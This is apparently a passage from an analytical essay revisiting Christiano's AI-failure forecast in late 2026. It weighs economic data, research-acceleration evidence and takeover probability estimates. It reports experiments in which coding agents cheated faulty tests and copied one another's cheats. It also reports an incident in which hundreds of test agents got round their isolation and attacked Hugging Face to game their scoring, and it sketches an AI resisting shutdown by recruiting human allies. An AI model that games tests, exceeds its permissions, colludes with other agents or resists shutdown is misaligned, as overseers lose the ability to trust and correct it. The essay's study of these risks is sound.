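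Kulveit and colleagues cite the 2019 essay for the point that AI labour may be too fast and complex for people to oversee. They also describe the essay as a case against sudden disempowerment, but that fits only its first half. They differ from the essay more on the remedy, because if they are right, solving intent alignment would not be enough. They say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this outcome. But Shulman's objection is stronger against their argument, since people with capable and obedient AI could ask it to help them organise. Kulveit and colleagues do propose AI delegates to represent people's interests, but they doubt whether enough people and countries would give up the profits of automation at the same time.

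In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička says that such accounts leave out how societies behave, because they include plenty of feedback that makes things worse and none that counteracts it. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight, so a gradual trend may reverse or break off abruptly. The expectation of powerful AI could cause an upheaval before the AI arrives.

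Christiano did consider populist reform and cautious states, and gave a reason why each would fail. The criticism applies more strongly to his 2021 remark that people wouldn't make much effort, for which he offered little argument. Resistance wouldn't necessarily make people safer, though, since a serious conflict is one of the shocks he thought could set off a correlated failure.

### Evidence from groups of AI agents

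There were no large groups of AI workers to study in 2019, but there were by 2026. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether cheating spreads among them. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program would fail. The instructions forbade agents to get round the tests and told them to report a task they couldn't complete. An agent could pass only by cheating, for instance by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

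Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. When agents could see a record of their teammates' work, 94% of those who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. What agents knew about the scoring also mattered, even when they had no example to copy. In one experiment, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated after reading that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests. Only 4 of 68 cheated when they were in a team, saw an empty record and were not told this. This is a small example of the proxy problem, since the agents had clear instructions about what people wanted and many tried to satisfy the measure instead.

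Catching the cheats did not stop cheating from spreading. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. These results are a partial answer to the objection that AI systems would have to coordinate to fail together, since they can do so by copying one another.

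The experiments differ greatly from a collapse of automated institutions. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Most agents were copies of one OpenAI model, whereas Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In the large networks, the cheating didn't carry over to a second problem, on which all 3,055 agents followed the rule. An agent may also copy a trick to pass a test without seeking influence.

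In a real incident in July 2026, AI agents went much further. OpenAI was testing them on cybersecurity tasks when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of these joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick the scoring system. They often recognised that the attack was outside their instructions, but this rarely stopped them. Many also helped their "peers" with no benefit to themselves, and some risked failing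 their own tasks to gather information for the group.

This looks a lot like Christiano's employee who tries to get control of the performance review. Hundreds of agents also joined a forbidden project within days, without any person organising them. The evidence that they were seeking lasting power is much weaker. They wanted access mainly to get a better score, and Greenblatt (2026) adds in a short summary that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. An influence-seeking system of the kind Christiano feared would have had good reason to behave well in a test and wait.

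About 95% of the agents were copies of one research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a more varied population might behave differently. Wijk and colleagues also had so much material that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they found were often unreliable. Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

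## How the forecast stands in late 2026

World economic growth is far below the rate Christiano forecast. The OECD expects output to grow by 3.2% in 2026 and by 3.3% in each of the two following years, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026). Output has to grow by about 19% a year to double in four years. At 3.3%, it rises by about 14% in four years and takes more than 21 years to double. The OECD thinks AI could raise yearly productivity growth by 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points if people used it more widely and intensively. Adding 0.6 points would bring output growth to 3.9% a year, and output would then take about 18 years to double.

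The doubling test depends on whether output doubles over four years before it doubles in a single year. Neither has happened, and these figures don't settle which will come first. But if very powerful AI is close, there is little time left for a slow takeoff. For output to double over the four years from 2025 to 2028, it would have to grow by about 37% a year in 2027 and 2028. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and doubled output within a year, the takeoff would almost certainly count as fast.

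### Heavy investment, ordinary growth

AI's largest economic effect so far is on investment. Goldman Sachs puts companies' AI-related capital spending at over $1 trillion worldwide in 2026, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). US investment in AI hardware is $697 billion above its 2022 level, a rise equal to 2.1% of national output. Christiano expected investors to pay for the intermediate steps towards AGI, and in 2021 he thought spending would reach trillions, so this part of his forecast looks sound. But building data centres adds to output whether or not the AI in them ever does much useful work.

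AI labour has spread less dramatically. Lichtenberg cites a Census Bureau survey in which 25.0% of US business establishments use AI, 2.3 percentage points more than firms had predicted six months earlier. Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. But a business can count as using AI even if it uses it very little. The OECD found that fewer than one person in ten uses AI every day, and that most firms that use it have not reorganised their work around it.

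The effects on jobs are similarly modest. Goldman counted 208,000 layoffs that US companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026. Employers blamed AI for only 1,265 job cuts in October, down from a record 38,579 in May. These counts don't include jobs lost when companies stop hiring. Goldman also estimated that data-centre building had pushed construction employment 319,000 above its trend since 2022, but those jobs end when the buildings are finished.

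Yudkowsky predicted ordinary economic growth until very late in AI development, and so far he has been right. The growth figures are weaker evidence against Christiano than they look, because while AI is a small part of the economy, even its fast growth barely affects total output. Christiano expected weaker AI systems to have already transformed the world just before AGI, and the economy does not show such a transformation.

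### Faster progress inside AI companies

There is better evidence of acceleration in AI research. METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR studied data on staff, computing power, and released and unreleased models, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

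The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 times if the analysis includes models from other companies. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year, but Anthropic also redacted the bottleneck analysis, so outsiders can't check this.

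If METR is right, an intelligence explosion may be starting in much the way Christiano described in 2021, with AI first doubling the speed of AI research. People may be able to observe it, as he expected, without being ready for it. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, had expected AI to speed up research by only 15 to 30% this year.

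In their November interview, Patel and Christiano discussed why revenue growth is slowing if AI progress has doubled. One likely reason is that some of the fastest progress is in models that only a company's own staff use, which earn it nothing directly. Mowshowitz says that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump, but that the acceleration is clear once unreleased models are included. METR's evidence also comes largely from tasks with clear answers, whereas much paid work has no answer that anyone can check.

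If either explanation is right, revenue is a poor guide to what the best systems can do. This is close to Kokotajlo's objection that people could pass the point of no return before economic growth changed much.

### What Christiano now expects

In September, Christiano (2026) described in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* how people could lose control of AI very soon. AI would first have to fully automate AI research. OpenAI had predicted that it might have systems capable of this within 18 months, and Christiano thought full automation could easily take anywhere from several months to several years. Each improvement in algorithms would then give the company more and better automated researchers, which would make further improvements.

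If this feedback were strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and shortages of computing power, six months of it could bring more algorithmic progress than there has been since 2017, when Google researchers published the Transformer, the design behind modern language models. Christiano believed this would produce superintelligence, and that people would permanently lose control of it without more robust alignment.

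Christiano gave more warnings in November, first in the Hinton Lectures, an annual series in Toronto organised by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes Christiano's definition of an AI takeover, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one trying to stop the US military. He gave further estimates in the interview with Patel, and each of his estimates has its own conditions.

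| When | Event | Probability | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | Irreversible loss of control within one year | 4% | All things considered |
| September | The same within three years | 15% | All things considered |
| November lectures | AI takeover within three years | About a coin flip | Development continues as fast as possible |
| November interview | Superintelligence within one year | About one in three | Development does not slow |
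| November interview | AI takeover within one year | Nearer 10% than 1% | None stated |
| November interview | AI takeover within one year | Significantly more than 10% | Developers go at full speed, without precautions that would slow them much |

The coin flip and the 15% are not directly comparable, because the 15% allows for governments or companies slowing down. The 4% and the rough 10% are more comparable, and his estimate of the risk over one year seems to have more than doubled in about two months. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano attributed his change of view to METR's finding and to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI and Anthropic systems had produced in about a month. Christiano said in the interview that he was speaking as a private citizen. In September he had described his percentages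 as subjective beliefs and said he had no model that could give precise or stable ones.

### How this differs from the picture of 2019

Christiano's September statement does not mention his 2018 forecast, but the two differ mainly in where the decisive change happens. In *What failure looks like*, AI runs companies, police forces and armies before people lose control, and their dependence on it makes the loss permanent. In the 2026 scenario, the decisive change happens inside a few AI companies, at a time when three-quarters of US business establishments report no use of AI.

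An AI company can get ahead of the rest of the economy because it can use a new model in its own research almost immediately, while a hospital or an insurer may need years to change its procedures. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, describes how this could lead to a sudden change. He thinks AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and says that a system that can solve one of mathematics' most famous open problems can't edit his videos. But he argues that AI that is unusually good at AI research could make as much progress in one year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6, and that the resulting systems would be good at most other things too.

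This possibility weakens the second premise of Christiano's 2018 argument, that an AI slightly worse than AGI would affect the economy almost as much as AGI. The premise is most plausible if AI improves across most kinds of work at about the same time. If AI becomes excellent at research while it is still poor at ordinary jobs, the last systems before AGI could change the economy far less than he supposed.

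He also now describes much faster progress. In the debate with Yudkowsky, he estimated that once AI's output matched that of human workers, AI would take about a year to become twice as useful. In September 2026, he thought that six months of fully automated research could bring more than nine years' worth of algorithmic progress. The two estimates start from different points and measure different things, but the second describes rapid progress. Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* that Christiano, speaking in Toronto, described AI going from fairly moderate effects to "superhuman" in just a few months.

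Much of Christiano's earlier forecast still stands. In 2019 he wrote that a fast takeoff would move the same problems into an AI lab. In his account of the cause, which has changed little, developers train AI agents to maximize reward, and this could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they have done. In September he added that recent incidents had shown this to be more than a theoretical possibility. Mowshowitz (2026) judges in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that, apart from the timing, the world Christiano describes is remarkably close to the one he might have described in 2016.

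Confusion also still helps the AI in Christiano's forecast. In his 2019 version, people could not agree whether anything had gone wrong. Gibbs reports that in the lectures, Christiano imagined a government trying to shut down a dangerous AI while the AI recruited human allies and set people with conflicting aims against one another. An ordinary person would not know whether the problem was the AI itself or a government or technology company abusing it.

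Competition still makes it hard to stop, but for a new reason. In the 2019 essay, cautious states fell behind because they refused to automate. Christiano now worries that a foreign power will steal a powerful model, or the methods for building it, forcing the United States to choose between continuing with something it thinks unsafe and letting a rival go on alone. He wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can prevent such theft. Constantin reports that he thinks this would take at least months, possibly six to twelve. He admits that few people share this view.

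### The case for slower change

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think AI will transform society only as fast as people and organisations change. For example, AI may well find promising drugs sooner, but clinical trials take years because of safety risks and regulation. They think such bottlenecks should be studied and, where possible, loosened, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

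The economic figures fit this argument well. The argument is less reassuring about a takeover that begins inside an AI company, because AI could improve its own successors without waiting for hospitals or regulators. For that case, Kapoor and colleagues argue instead that AI is doing much better on tasks whose results are easy to check than on open-ended ones, and that most tests of self-improvement use easily checked tasks. When they had AI agents do open-ended AI research and write papers about it, expert reviewers firmly rejected the results. The researchers plan to repeat the test with newer models.

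Whether AI can take over AI research therefore depends partly on how much of that research has checkable results. Patel thinks much of it does. For example, researchers can measure how well a model predicts text it has not seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. One of his critics, Cindy Wu, replied that most of the work lies in turning vague ideas into measures that an AI can't game. Christiano has long had the same worry about proxies, but here it is a reason to expect slower progress. That is only partly comforting, because developers who used poor measures might still get very capable AI that pursued the wrong things.

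Other sceptics argue that research gets harder as it advances. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarises several of their arguments. Ramez Naam argued in September that AI could automate only short stretches of AI research, and that faster progress would need exponentially more money and computing power. He also saw no sign of acceleration, which METR's report has since called into question. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has sped up, but find that each further step takes more resources. They conclude that an intelligence explosion is less likely because new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

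Whether AI research produces an explosion in progress depends on how much harder each improvement is to find than the last. Suppose that every doubling in the quality of algorithms also doubles the amount of research AI can do in a month, and that the first doubling takes six months. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before, the second takes four and a half months, and ten take less than two years, which is an explosion. If each needs three times as much, the second takes nine months, ten take more than fifty years, and there is no explosion. Real research also needs computing power for experiments, which is harder for AI to increase. Christiano called the existing evidence on the feedback from better algorithms to faster research "very uncertain", but thought the feedback might be strong enough to produce an explosion.

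Smith increasingly doubts that people worried about AI safety should be arguing about an intelligence explosion. The first half of *What failure looks like* partly supports this doubt, because it describes how institutions could drift out of human control without one. That story requires many years for AI to spread through companies and governments and for people to grow used to relying on it. If Kapoor and colleagues are right about the pace of change, Christiano's gradual story has more time to come true than it would in the scenario he now fears most.
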